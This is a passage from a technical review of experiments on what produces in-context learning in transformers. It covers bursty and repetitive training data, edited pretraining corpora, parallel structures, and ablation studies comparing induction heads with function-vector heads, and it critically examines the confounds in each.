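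*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) compared contexts with three different images of the query's class, three exact copies of the query, and one exact copy. Exact copies made in-context learning stronger and less likely to fade, and one copy was enough to produce it. On three harder image collections, containing photographs and textures, the original bursty recipe produced no in-context learning, but adding exact copies did.

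Bratulić and colleagues explain this by two steps that the network must learn together, matching the query to a similar image in the context and connecting each label to the image before it. Neither step lowers the loss without the other. An exact copy makes the matching trivial, so the network can learn the connection first. They conclude that burstiness is not essential. But even with only one copy, the query's class still recurs in the context, so they have shown that the class doesn't need to recur several times, but not that it doesn't need to recur at all.

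Their other proposed cause, the difficulty of memorizing, raises the same problem. When they replaced the correct label with a random one in 20% of sequences, strong in-context learning appeared with as few as 200 characters, where there had been none before. Random labels make memorizing harder, but in a bursty sequence they also make the context the only place to find the answer, which directly rewards in-context learning. Increasing the number of characters also changes two things at once, because in a run of fixed length, sixteen times as many characters means that each occurs a sixteenth as often.

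Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied two properties of repetition: frequency and reliability. When a token A that was earlier followed by B appears again, the pair can repeat. Frequency is the share of tokens that create such an opportunity, and reliability is the probability that B then follows. The researchers generated text from the token-pair statistics of web pages, using different combinations of frequency and reliability, and trained a two-layer transformer on each, for a total of 60 models.

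Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.5, but not when the two values were swapped. Both corpora contain the same number of repeated pairs, because the product of frequency and reliability is 0.05 in each, so counting repetitions alone would not distinguish them.

Aoyama and colleagues found that no single property of fully artificial text was enough, by their main measure, to produce induction heads. Even very frequent and reliable repetition failed when the underlying process chose each token independently of the previous one. Zipfian frequencies and the grouping of tokens into categories made a difference only when repetition was near the borderline for forming induction heads. In one such condition, induction heads formed only in the corpus that combined Zipfian frequencies, categories and dependence between neighbouring tokens. An experiment run only at the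 borderline might therefore have suggested that Zipfian frequencies were indispensable, even though they had no effect when repetition was plentiful. All these runs measured the formation of induction heads rather than few-shot accuracy.

### From artificial data to natural text

Many of these programs produce training sequences that already look like test prompts. Chan and colleagues' network is trained and tested on sequences of eight labelled examples followed by a query. Raventós and colleagues' network is likewise trained only on inputs paired with answers. Most web pages look nothing like this. Xie and colleagues' documents are closer to ordinary text in that they are not lists of demonstrations, but the networks trained on them learned only to recognize concepts they already had.

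Natural text may also lead to in-context learning in a different way. In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang (2024) trained a model that has no attention or word-order information and predicts each word from the average of the other words in the sentence. They used artificial sentences in which some tokens often occurred together, as a country does with its capital. Given a list of such pairs and a new country, the model could name the capital, an ability that resembles in-context learning.

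That success requires no learning from the demonstrations, since the country's name alone suggests its capital. In a harder version, some sentences paired countries with capitals and others paired them with currencies, so the model had to infer from the demonstrations which to give. It did this perfectly when half the sentences contained two pairs and half contained none. It scored zero when every sentence contained two pairs and the filler words gave no clue to the relation. Wibisono and Wang attribute this failure to the loss function. They prove that tasks with unfamiliar tokens require information about position, and caution that their result does not show that transformers learn from co-occurrence. So co-occurrence can be enough for recognizing a relation, but something else must explain how a model handles new symbols.

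Another reason for caution is that the bursty recipe did not carry over from handwritten characters to photographs of animals, so its relevance to English prose needs separate evidence. Adding properties of language to the artificial data only partly addresses this problem. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) includes both Zipfian frequencies and burstiness, based on earlier experiments. This makes the data more realistic in two respects, but it cannot show that these two properties are the ones that matter in real text.

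Defenders of artificial data can reply that it was meant to show which mechanisms are possible, not to settle what happens in natural text. Such a demonstration can refute a claim that something else is necessary. For example, an experiment with a tiny network showed that a transformer can learn to handle new labels without being trained explicitly on constantly changing labels.

Artificial data also yields predictions about language models. The performance of Xie and colleagues' transformers varied by 10 to 40 points with the order of the demonstrations, and was sometimes better with no demonstrations than with a few. GPT-3 was already known to show both effects. Reproducing known effects is weak support for an account, because many other accounts could probably reproduce them too. Raventós and colleagues' results lead to a prediction that could more easily prove false, which is that below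 some level of task diversity, more text of the same kind should make a language model worse at new tasks. Testing this would first require a way to count the tasks in ordinary text.

Singh and colleagues' results suggest that in-context learning could fade in language models trained for long enough. In 2023 they knew of no documented case, and proposed that the large vocabulary and Zipfian frequencies of natural text delay the decline. This is plausible because both did so in experiments on Omniglot. But unless someone calculates how long the delay should be, language models that show no fading cannot refute the prediction.

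Bratulić and colleagues provide a better example of a prediction that could have failed. They observed that text is full of exact repetitions, unlike collections of photographs, and inferred that the repetitions help. When they added copies to the image sequences, in-context learning appeared. They then tried recordings of electrical activity in the brain, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. On three new datasets, accuracy was 33 to 34% with burstiness alone, 35 to 39% with burstiness and random labels, and 38 to 48% when exact copies were added as well. These gains are modest, but the hypothesis was formed without these data. If it also holds for language, a model trained on real text with the repetitions broken up should show weaker in-context learning.

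## Changing the text that language models are trained on

Testing whether breaking up repetitions in real text weakens in-context learning requires training a language model on edited text. The edits range from replacing a whole corpus to changing single tokens. A small edit makes it clearer what changed, but researchers first have to find the feature they want to edit among billions of words. Because training is expensive, several groups have tested such edits on models that had already finished pretraining.

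### Swapping whole corpora

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, used the corpus of HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3 from the internet company Naver. The corpus came in labelled parts, including blogs, community forums, news and comment threads. They trained a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on each part, using the same tokenizer and number of steps. Their tests included classifying film reviews as positive or negative and sorting news headlines into seven topics, with 70 demonstrations in each prompt.

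| Training text | Film reviews, no demonstrations | Film reviews, 70 demonstrations | News topics, no demonstrations | News topics, 70 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 61.7 | 84.6 | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 75.3 | 83.5 | 49.3 | 60.7 |
| Comments | 57.7 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 36.2 |
| Forums | 69.4 | 57.8 | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| News | 55.0 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 14.4 |

The film-review scores are percentages, and always giving the more common label would score 50. The topic scores are F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, and the same strategy would score 8.

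With demonstrations, the model trained on blogs did about as well as the model trained on everything. The models trained on forums and on news did badly, and demonstrations made them worse. Even on news topics, the news model scored 48 without demonstrations and 14 with them, so its familiarity with the subject helped only when the prompt contained no demonstrations.

Shin and colleagues compare the corpora mainly by few-shot accuracy. Ranking them by how much demonstrations improve accuracy gives a different order. On film reviews, demonstrations added 22 points for the comments model and only 8 for the blog model, which was already good at the task without them.

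The amount of text does not explain the weak results. When Shin and colleagues cut four of the corpora to 27 billion tokens each, the blog and comments models still labelled about 80% of film reviews correctly, and the forum and news models about 50%. The weak models could also learn the task, since all five models in the table scored 91 to 92% after fine-tuning.

Mixing corpora sometimes helped a lot. On a reading test, a model trained on a question-and-answer site answered 5% of questions exactly right, and one trained on encyclopedias answered 1%. A model trained on both answered 42%, although the encyclopedias added only 1.7 billion tokens to the site's 27 billion. Mixing forums with news raised the score only to 9%.

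These experiments change the training corpus, so the size of the model and the skill of its developers cannot explain the differences in results. But replacing news with blogs also changes the subject, vocabulary, layout, length, repetition and much else. The experiment supports the claim that this news corpus produces worse few-shot accuracy than this blog corpus, but any of these differences could be the reason. The number of passes over the text also varied in the main comparison. Every model was trained on 150 billion tokens, so training on a 27-billion-token corpus took more than five passes.

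Some of the results could also be due to chance. Shin and colleagues report how much scores vary with the choice of demonstrations, but not how much they vary between training runs. Exact answers on the reading test fell from 49% to 11% when the blog corpus was halved from 54 to 27 billion tokens, yet a model trained on a mixed collection of only 6 billion tokens scored 30%. The drop could reflect a real threshold or one unlucky training run.

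### Selecting passages that help

Instead of comparing kinds of text, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, looked for individual passages that help. They used gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust a model's weights to change its loss fastest. For each passage w, they calculated

cos(∇L<sub>pretraining</sub>(w), ∇L<sub>prompts</sub>)

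The first gradient is for predicting the passage, and the second is for correctly answering a set of few-shot prompts. A cosine near 1 between them means training on the passage would move the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the prompts.

They applied this to OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and searched 2.5 million passages, about 3% of its pretraining corpus. In each round they took the 400 best matches, trained the model on them briefly and used the updated model to guide the next round. After at most five rounds they had up to 2,000 passages. They then briefly continued pretraining the original model on these passages and compared it with models trained on the same number of random passages.

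The selected text improved accuracy on four of the six tasks used to select it. The largest gain was in spam detection, where the model scored 64.7% after training on the selected passages and 46.6% after training on random ones. The task has two possible answers and the original model got 45% right, so part of the gain may come from correcting a bias towards one answer. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. Passages selected for sorting news raised spam detection accuracy by 13 points, although those selected for spam detection slightly lowered accuracy on film reviews.

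Han and colleagues reported the best result from one to five rounds, which favours the selected text. If five scores vary independently, the best one is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. Given the spread they found with random passages, choosing the best score would add 5 points on the spam task, far less than the observed gain. On judging whether a story is coherent, it would add nearly 2 points, almost as much as the observed gain of 2.2.

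They also tested the models without demonstrations, because the selected text might have taught the tasks directly. Training on this text improved these scores little or not at all, and the spam detection score fell from 44.4% to 43.8%. The text therefore appears to have improved how the models use demonstrations, although that could include recognizing a known task better as well as learning a new one.

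Han and colleagues then compared the selected passages with random ones. The selected passages were no closer in subject to the tasks, but they contained more rare tokens, which is similar to the finding that rare classes promote in-context learning in artificial data. Distant context also reduced the loss less on the selected passages than on random ones.

The accuracy gain is interventional evidence that continued pretraining on the selected passages helps this model. The finding about rare tokens is correlational, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, because they selected passages by gradient, not by token frequency. Texts full of rare tokens, such as parts catalogues, often also have a uniform format, and the format could be causing the gain. To test this, researchers would have to vary only the frequency of rare tokens.

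### Removing parallel structures

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, started with a hypothesis about which feature of the training text produces in-context learning, then tried to remove that feature. Ordinary text seldom contains lists of labelled examples, but a document often contains phrases with a similar pattern. In one of their examples, "mortality rates again in 2015" is followed later by "Infant mortality in 2013". A model that uses the first phrase to help predict the year in the second is doing something like learning from a demonstration.

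A phrase is represented as a pair (c, x), where x is its last token and c is the context before it. A parallel structure consists of two phrases in the same context window (the text that a model reads at once) that follow the same distribution. The two phrases need not share any words. For example, "Among Palestine" and "in Gaza" form a parallel structure because both are prepositional phrases naming a place in the same region.

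Nobody can tell directly whether two phrases come from the same distribution, so Chen and colleagues used a test based on learning. If two phrases are examples of the same pattern, training on the earlier one should help a model predict the later one. They take one gradient step on the earlier phrase (c<sub>f</sub>, x<sub>f</sub>), with learning rate η:

w<sub>f</sub> = w + η∇ log p(x<sub>f</sub> | c<sub>f</sub>; w)

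The strength of the parallel structure is the resulting change in the log-probability of the later token x<sub>l</sub>:

α = log p(x<sub>l</sub> | c<sub>l</sub>; w<sub>f</sub>) − log p(x<sub>l</sub> | c<sub>l</sub>; w)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "2013" a probability of 0.020 after "Infant mortality in", and that one training step on "mortality rates again in 2015" raises this probability to 0.022. Then α = ln(0.022/0.020), or about 0.095 nats. An α near zero would suggest that the phrases have little in common.

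Because scoring every pair separately would take too long, Chen and colleagues trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time and gave the model only a few tokens of context before each later token. The scores for 10,000 windows had a correlation of 0.71 with those from separate updates. This shortcut identifies a later token and a stretch of earlier text that helps to predict it, but not which phrase in that stretch is the partner. The detected partners were 343 tokens apart on average, and the patterns included repeated phrases, matching grammar, dates after line breaks, and basketball players followed by their positions.

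To remove a parallel structure, Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token from the whole vocabulary. They did this for the highest-scoring 5, 10, 15 or 20%. They then continued pretraining GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text, which came from an open imitation of GPT-2's original corpus. They trained other copies of the models on unaltered text or, as a matched control, on text with the same number of randomly chosen tokens replaced.

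The outcome was few-shot accuracy on nine tasks, including changing a verb's tense, telling synonyms from antonyms and copying the input. Prompts contained 64, 96 or 128 demonstrations. The scores below are averages, in percentage points above guessing:

| Parameters | Untouched text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | about 22.5 | 17.3 | 5.1 |
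| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Compared with training on untouched text, removing parallel structures lowered the score by an average of 51.1% across the four model sizes, and random replacement lowered it by 1.5%. These are relative drops, so a fall from 40 to 20 points above guessing counts as 50%.

Chen and colleagues ran two further conditions to check whether a simpler feature was responsible for the effect. In the first, they left pairs of phrases intact if both phrases ended in the same two tokens. The score still fell by 37.9%, so exact repetition of token pairs does not account for the whole effect, although the damaged pairs could still include some that shared only their last token. In the second, they replaced tokens that distant context made easier to predict but that were not part of a detected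 parallel structure. This lowered the score by 17.5%. Damaging long-range dependencies in general therefore lowered the score much less than damaging the same number of parallel structures, though the two sets of tokens may also have differed in how strongly they depended on earlier text.

### Whether the models could still do the tasks

Few-shot accuracy also depends on what a model already knows, so the altered text might have lowered the scores by damaging GPT-2's knowledge of, say, verb tenses. Chen and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the models on 128 examples of each task. The models trained without parallel structures then did about as well as those trained with random noise, with average accuracies of 49.9% and 50.4% at the smallest size and 62.4% and 62.1% at the largest. If removing parallel structures had permanently destroyed the knowledge needed for the tasks, the models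 trained without them should have done worse after fine-tuning too. The similar scores therefore support the conclusion that removing parallel structures harmed the use of demonstrations more than task ability.

This check has two weaknesses. Fine-tuning can repair damage as well as reveal what a model knows, so equal scores afterwards do not prove that the models were equally capable before. A fine-tuned model also no longer needs to learn the task from a long prompt, so the check could miss a general loss of the ability to use distant text. Such a loss could lower few-shot accuracy and also make the model worse at following a story or answering questions about a long passage. Testing the same models on long passages would show how specific the damage was to few-shot learning.

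### Unlearning and acquisition

The main difficulty with this design is that GPT-2 could already learn in context before the experiment began. When the altered text follows "Infant mortality in" with "walrus", the model predicts a year, partly because a similar phrase came earlier, and training makes that prediction less probable. Over many such examples, the model learns to rely less on patterns in earlier text. In the control, the nonsense falls at random places, so it contradicts such patterns less often.

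Chen and colleagues chose random tokens because they wanted the models to unlearn the ability, and they expected that merely skipping the tokens during further training would leave it intact. But a model can unlearn an ability through text that had no part in producing it. If in-context learning had come from some other feature and GPT-2 had later applied it to parallel structures, training the model to expect random tokens in those structures could still weaken in-context learning everywhere. The experiment is good evidence that predicting parallel structures and using demonstrations depend on something in common, but weaker evidence about where the ability came from.

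When Chen and colleagues left repetitions intact, the score on the copying task still fell by 81.8%, even though the training text contained plenty of material to copy. They infer that models generalize from one kind of parallel structure to another. But the score would also be expected to fall if the noise had taught the models to rely less on earlier text in general.

The average for random replacement combines a fall of about 23% in the smallest model with gains of 10% and 6% in the two largest. In the largest model, random noise lowered the score for changing a word's case from 85 to 78 points, but raised the score for deciding whether a token occurs in a list from 17 to 22. Perhaps training on text that contains arbitrary tokens helps with tasks about arbitrary tokens. Because noise alone affects the scores, the models trained with random noise are a better baseline than those trained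 on untouched text. Compared with that baseline, removing parallel structures still lowered the score by 71, 52, 43 and 42%, from the smallest model to the largest.

Chen and colleagues used a learning rate three times as high for the two smaller models, so each update could erase more of what those models had learned. The shrinking percentages therefore do not necessarily mean that larger models depend less on parallel structures.

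The detector also makes the claim harder to interpret, because it selects tokens that GPT-2 predicts better after a training step on earlier text, and in-context learning means predicting better because of earlier text. It may therefore select the tokens that earlier text most helps this kind of model predict, whatever the structure. For example, a training step on 128 tokens from a medical article will raise the probability of later medical words even if no two phrases share a pattern. The claim would be easier to interpret if researchers also removed structures defined without the detector, such as lists and tables, and got a similar result.

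### What training from scratch adds

Training from scratch on edited text avoids the problem of unlearning, because a network with random weights has no in-context learning to lose. Researchers can see whether the ability never appears, appears later or plateaus at a lower level, and they can also use gentler methods to remove a feature.

| Edit | Effect on the feature | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
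| Replace its tokens with random ones | The pattern breaks | The model learns to expect nonsense, and later text follows nonsense |
| Keep its tokens but ignore the error in predicting them | The model reads the pattern but gets no practice in completing it | Fewer predictions contribute to training |
| Move its phrases into different documents | The pattern no longer occurs within one document | The documents become less coherent |

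Each edit needs a matched control. If researchers ignore the prediction error on tokens in parallel structures, the control run should ignore it on the same number of other tokens that are about as common and as predictable. A direct test of Chen and colleagues' hypothesis would train models from scratch under both conditions, with several random seeds, then measure few-shot accuracy with ordinary and meaningless labels.

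Aoyama and colleagues trained a two-layer model with 50 million parameters from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text. They selected text to vary the share of passages that contained at least one repeated pair of neighbouring tokens, and kept batch size and context length fixed. Induction heads became stronger as the share of passages with repetitions rose, and none formed when the share was only 30%. The share had no significant effect on when the heads began to form.

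This is close to the prediction about broken-up repetitions, and the result agrees with it, but Aoyama and colleagues again measured induction heads, not few-shot accuracy. The edit probably changed other features too, because ordinary prose constantly repeats pairs such as "of the", and passages with no repeated pair are likely to be unusual in other ways. They used two more seeds only for runs that varied batch size and context length.

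Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, selected text by its estimated effect on particular attention heads. They retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the early period in which induction heads form, starting either from scratch or from public checkpoints, and kept the original data order and seeds. For each training text z, they estimated

influence(z) = −∇L(z)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇f

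Here L(z) is the loss on the text z, f measures how strongly a head behaves like an induction head, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The calculation uses only the head's own weights and estimates how f would change if the text counted slightly more in training.

The researchers then either duplicated the most influential texts, up to 10% of the total, or stopped the model from learning from them. Removing these texts delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect. Token-loss difference rose and fell with the strength of the heads. However, the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the influential texts were removed or duplicated. The heads kept developing even when the model learned from only 5% of the texts during this period. The influential texts therefore affected how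 fast the heads formed but were not necessary for them to form.

Aoyama and colleagues' runs ended after a billion tokens, so some of the weaker heads might also have caught up with longer training.

Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database rows and repeated meaningless strings. Chen, Luo and Pan then tested this description, which Han and colleagues had left to future work. They had a language model extract patterns from the influential texts and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text to the training data raised induction-head scores by about 10 to 16% when the patterns came from the smallest model's influential texts. Because the generated texts were new, this is better evidence that the repetitive patterns matter than a description of the selected texts would be.

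Chen, Luo and Pan found that induction heads and token-loss difference changed together, and they regard this as causal evidence that the heads underlie in-context learning. But they changed the text, and repetitive text might improve both independently of each other. They acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders. Researchers can also keep the text the same and change the training method. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) does this when it compares a model called HAPAX with a standard one.

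None of these experiments trains a model from scratch on text without parallel structures and then measures few-shot accuracy, so they do not settle Chen and colleagues' hypothesis. But they show that editing natural text early in training can change how mechanisms and token-loss difference develop, without using noise to destroy an existing ability.

### Adding text to a trained model

Continued pretraining is easier to interpret when researchers add a feature and the model gains an ability it lacked. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented grammar. A prompt might give the rules that "big" adds the ending "-or" and "many" adds "-nak", then show words for "small one", "small many" and "big one". The model has to form the word for "big many" from a new stem, "wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies "-or-um" from the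 closest example, "big one", will write "wug-or-um".

Researchers took SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model trained on 2.1 trillion tokens, and trained copies of it on a billion more. The copies received the same text in the same order, except for 3% that the researchers replaced. For one copy, they substituted artificial documents containing definitions of word endings, followed by prompts for words that use them. For others, they substituted natural passages that define a term and later use it.

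The copy trained with artificial documents wrote the right word in 99% of cases. The copies trained with natural passages did so in about 1%, no better than the copy trained on the unchanged text. The artificial documents used different stems and endings from the test, so the model could not have memorized the answers. But they had the same form as the test, and scores on five other tasks changed by no more than 3 points.

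The natural passages evidently did not help at this dose, but definitions might still have contributed to the model's abilities earlier. Two trillion tokens of text must already have contained many definitions, so a few more may add little. The artificial documents also differed from the natural passages in several ways, including their invented words, format and explicit queries. As Yang and colleagues say, comparing whole training conditions does not isolate the property that matters.

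An experiment in a smaller model with 360 million parameters did rule out one candidate, by showing that practice with missing combinations of endings was not necessary. Some artificial documents required combinations that appeared nowhere else in the document, as the test does, while others required only combinations already shown on another word. The model gave correct answers 71% and 84% of the time in two runs with the first kind, and 65% and 77% in two runs with the second.

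In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real documents as short exercises. Each exercise defined a label, term or rule and asked a question that depended on the definition. They fine-tuned one copy of SmolLM2-1.7B on the exercises and another on the original documents. With made-up labels, the exercises raised accuracy by 17.6 points on classifying questions and by 17.2 points on classifying encyclopedia entries, although neither dataset appeared in the exercises. The exercises did not improve performance on the invented grammar, and they lowered some scores for reasoning about relations between people and objects.

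The original documents control well for subject matter, because both copies of the model trained on material from the same sources. But rewriting the documents added definitions, invented names and a question-and-answer format all at once. A further control could keep the questions and format but make the answers available without the definitions, to test whether the model improves because it has to use what the prompt defines.

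## Disabling parts of a trained model

Interfering with the attention heads of a trained model links them to behaviour more directly than editing the training text does. It takes no training, so researchers can repeat it for thousands of heads and prompts. It tests component claims, which are about the parts a trained model uses for a task. Most of the dispute is about whether induction heads or function-vector heads matter more.

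### How an induction head continues a pattern

An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a model has read "Ada Quill sang and Ada", with each word as one token. At every position, the earlier head adds information about the token just before:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Ada | Quill | sang | and | Ada |
| Added by the earlier head | nothing | comes after "Ada" | comes after "Quill" | comes after "sang" | comes after "and" |

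At position 5, the induction head compares the current token, "Ada", with this added information and finds a match at position 2. It attends to position 2 and copies "Quill" from there, which makes "Quill" more probable as the next token.

The mechanism needs two layers because a head's attention pattern is computed by comparing what two positions contain. Without the earlier head, position 2 contains only "Quill", and nothing there shows that "Ada" came before it.

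Because the rule works for any tokens, researchers can use random ones to detect induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model a string of 50 random tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes from each token in the second copy to the token that came after it in the first copy.

Heads that pass this test may also do other things. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one that matched words across English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number stands for a combination of categories (month and animal, colour and fruit). It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination as the current one, even if the lines shared no words.

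Induction can also make a model's predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The models got better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### What to put in place of a head's output

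At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers to which every attention head adds its output. Researchers disable a head by replacing its output, and the replacement they choose determines what the experiment compares.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, so researchers compare the model with a version in which the head adds nothing. However, the later layers were trained with the head's output present. Suppose one number in that output ranges from 4 to 6 depending on the prompt. A zero is outside the range that the later layers were trained on, so it may disrupt them even if the head carried no useful information.

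Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, here 5. This removes only the part that varies, so the original model is compared with one in which the head gives the same output for every prompt. The texts used to compute the average determine what is removed. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their whole collection of tasks. If they had averaged only over prompts about capital cities, the replacement would still have contained the information they wanted to remove, that the task was to name capitals.

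Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from its run on another prompt. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, used it to separate working out an answer from choosing the word for it. One prompt asked whether one sentence follows from another and used the labels "true" and "false". A second prompt asked the same question about different sentences but used "cat" for true and "dog" for false. They picked cases in which the model answered "true" to the first prompt and "dog" to the second. During the second run, they replaced the model's activations at the last token, up to a chosen layer, with those from the first run.

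If the output changes from "dog" to "cat", the answer has come from the first prompt and the label word from the second. In Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, Tao and colleagues saw this change most often when they patched around layers 18 to 20. A patch at a much earlier layer should have little effect, because the model has not yet computed the answer, and a patch at the last layer carries over the word "true". As a baseline, they patched between two prompts that both used "true" and "false", which shows how often a patch changes the answer when the labels need no translation.

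Patching can show what information a part of the model carries, whereas ablation shows only that something changes without that part. But a patching result applies only to the pairs of prompts tested, and a patched run still combines values that would not normally occur together.

### The first case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues made the original case for induction heads in 2022 by studying 34 transformers. They trained each model once and saved copies during training. The small models had one to six layers. Some had only attention heads, while others also had MLPs, blocks of neurons that process each position separately. The full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters.

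In the full-scale models, induction heads formed and token-loss difference jumped between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, this was 1 to 2% of the way through. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little token-loss difference.

Olsson and colleagues pointed out a possible confounder, which is that models may learn at this stage to combine heads from different layers in general. That would make induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible at the same time. They also had at most 15 saved copies of each full-scale model, so two changes could seem simultaneous even if one came well before the other.

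They therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. A head chooses where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. In the altered models, every key included some of the previous position's key:

new k<sub>j</sub> = s · k<sub>j</sub> + (1 − s) · k<sub>j−1</sub>

Here, s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. In the example above, the key for "Quill" now contains some of the key for "Ada", so an induction head no longer depends on an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did show the jump in token-loss difference, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

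This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because Olsson and colleagues intervened and both outcomes changed together. But the intervention gives every head access to the previous token, so it doesn't isolate induction heads and could also help any other mechanism that uses this information.

The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from zero ablation in small models, which disables a single head by setting its output to zero. Removing a head normally also changes where later heads attend. To prevent this, every attention pattern was recorded from a run of the intact model and imposed on a second run without the head. In small models made only of attention heads, induction heads accounted for almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens, which was the paper's measure of in-context learning.

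They did not run ablations on the full-scale models. The cost of testing every head grows with roughly the 1.33rd power of model size, so a model a thousand times larger costs about ten thousand times as much to test. Their own summary of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
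| Induction heads produce most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"Mechanistic" evidence here means an argument from how the heads work. A head that copies what followed the current token's previous occurrence must help whenever text repeats itself. This is persuasive evidence that such heads cause some in-context learning, but little evidence that they cause most of it.

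### Heads that score high on both measures

Yin and Steinhardt tested larger models and included a rival explanation. Their 12 models were seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. To score function-vector heads, they used a form of patching in which they ran the model on a prompt with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. As an invented example, suppose a prompt pairs countries with the wrong capitals, and the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.10 as the capital of Peru. If replacing one head's output raises this to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. For the ablations, Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 26 tasks and tested the effect of removing them on 19 others, so that they did not select heads using the test tasks.

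The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

This correlation can confound an ablation. For example, removing the 100 strongest induction heads might lower few-shot accuracy by 20 points. If ten of those heads also carry function vectors, and removing only those ten lowers accuracy by 19 points, then the other 90 contribute almost nothing. A researcher who never measured function-vector scores would attribute the whole drop to induction.

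Yin and Steinhardt's first round of mean ablations did not account for the problem. Ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy the most, but ablating induction heads also reduced it more than ablating random heads did. As they ablated more heads, up to 20% of the total, the effects of ablating the two groups became more similar, perhaps because the groups shared more heads.

In the second round, Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads but spared any in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage, and more in larger models. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally. The results were similar when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros or with another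 head's output.

However, the comparison somewhat favors the function-vector heads. A function-vector score measures how much a head helps a model answer few-shot prompts, so heads with high scores should matter for few-shot accuracy almost by construction. The induction score measures attention to random tokens and has no such link to few-shot accuracy. Sparing the top function-vector heads also leaves intact whichever induction heads contribute most to few-shot answers, including any that help because they copy patterns. The result is good evidence that, in these models and tasks, heads that do induction and little else are dispensable, but weaker evidence that induction itself is dispensable.

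### Why the outcome measure matters so much

Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from the use of different outcome measures. Olsson and colleagues used token-loss difference, and on that measure Yin and Steinhardt's larger models also depended more on induction heads.

A later experiment helps to explain why the measures rank the heads differently. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion in models of about 3 billion parameters and recorded the loss at every position. After they removed function-vector heads, the extra loss soon levelled off, while the extra loss from removing induction heads kept growing as the text got longer. Invented numbers show what this does to the score:

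| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.90 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| Without function-vector heads | 3.20 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
| Without induction heads | 2.95 | 2.70 | 0.25 |

Removing function-vector heads does more harm at both positions, yet the token-loss difference doesn't change, because subtraction cancels any damage that is equal early and late. Similarly, in the standard model of Kapl and colleagues, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens, although removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more. Studies that report this measure after an ablation should therefore also report the early and late losses.

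Kapl and colleagues also found that reliance on induction heads depends on how a network is built. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third ran one block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. But removing larger shares of the induction heads harmed the duplicated and looped models more than the ordinary one, on both measures.

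Duplication had copied existing induction heads. Ten of the twelve strongest in the grown model came from two heads that were already strong before the first duplication. A claim about the components of one model may therefore not hold for another model trained on the same text, although one model of each kind is weak evidence.

### Evidence for induction heads in few-shot tasks

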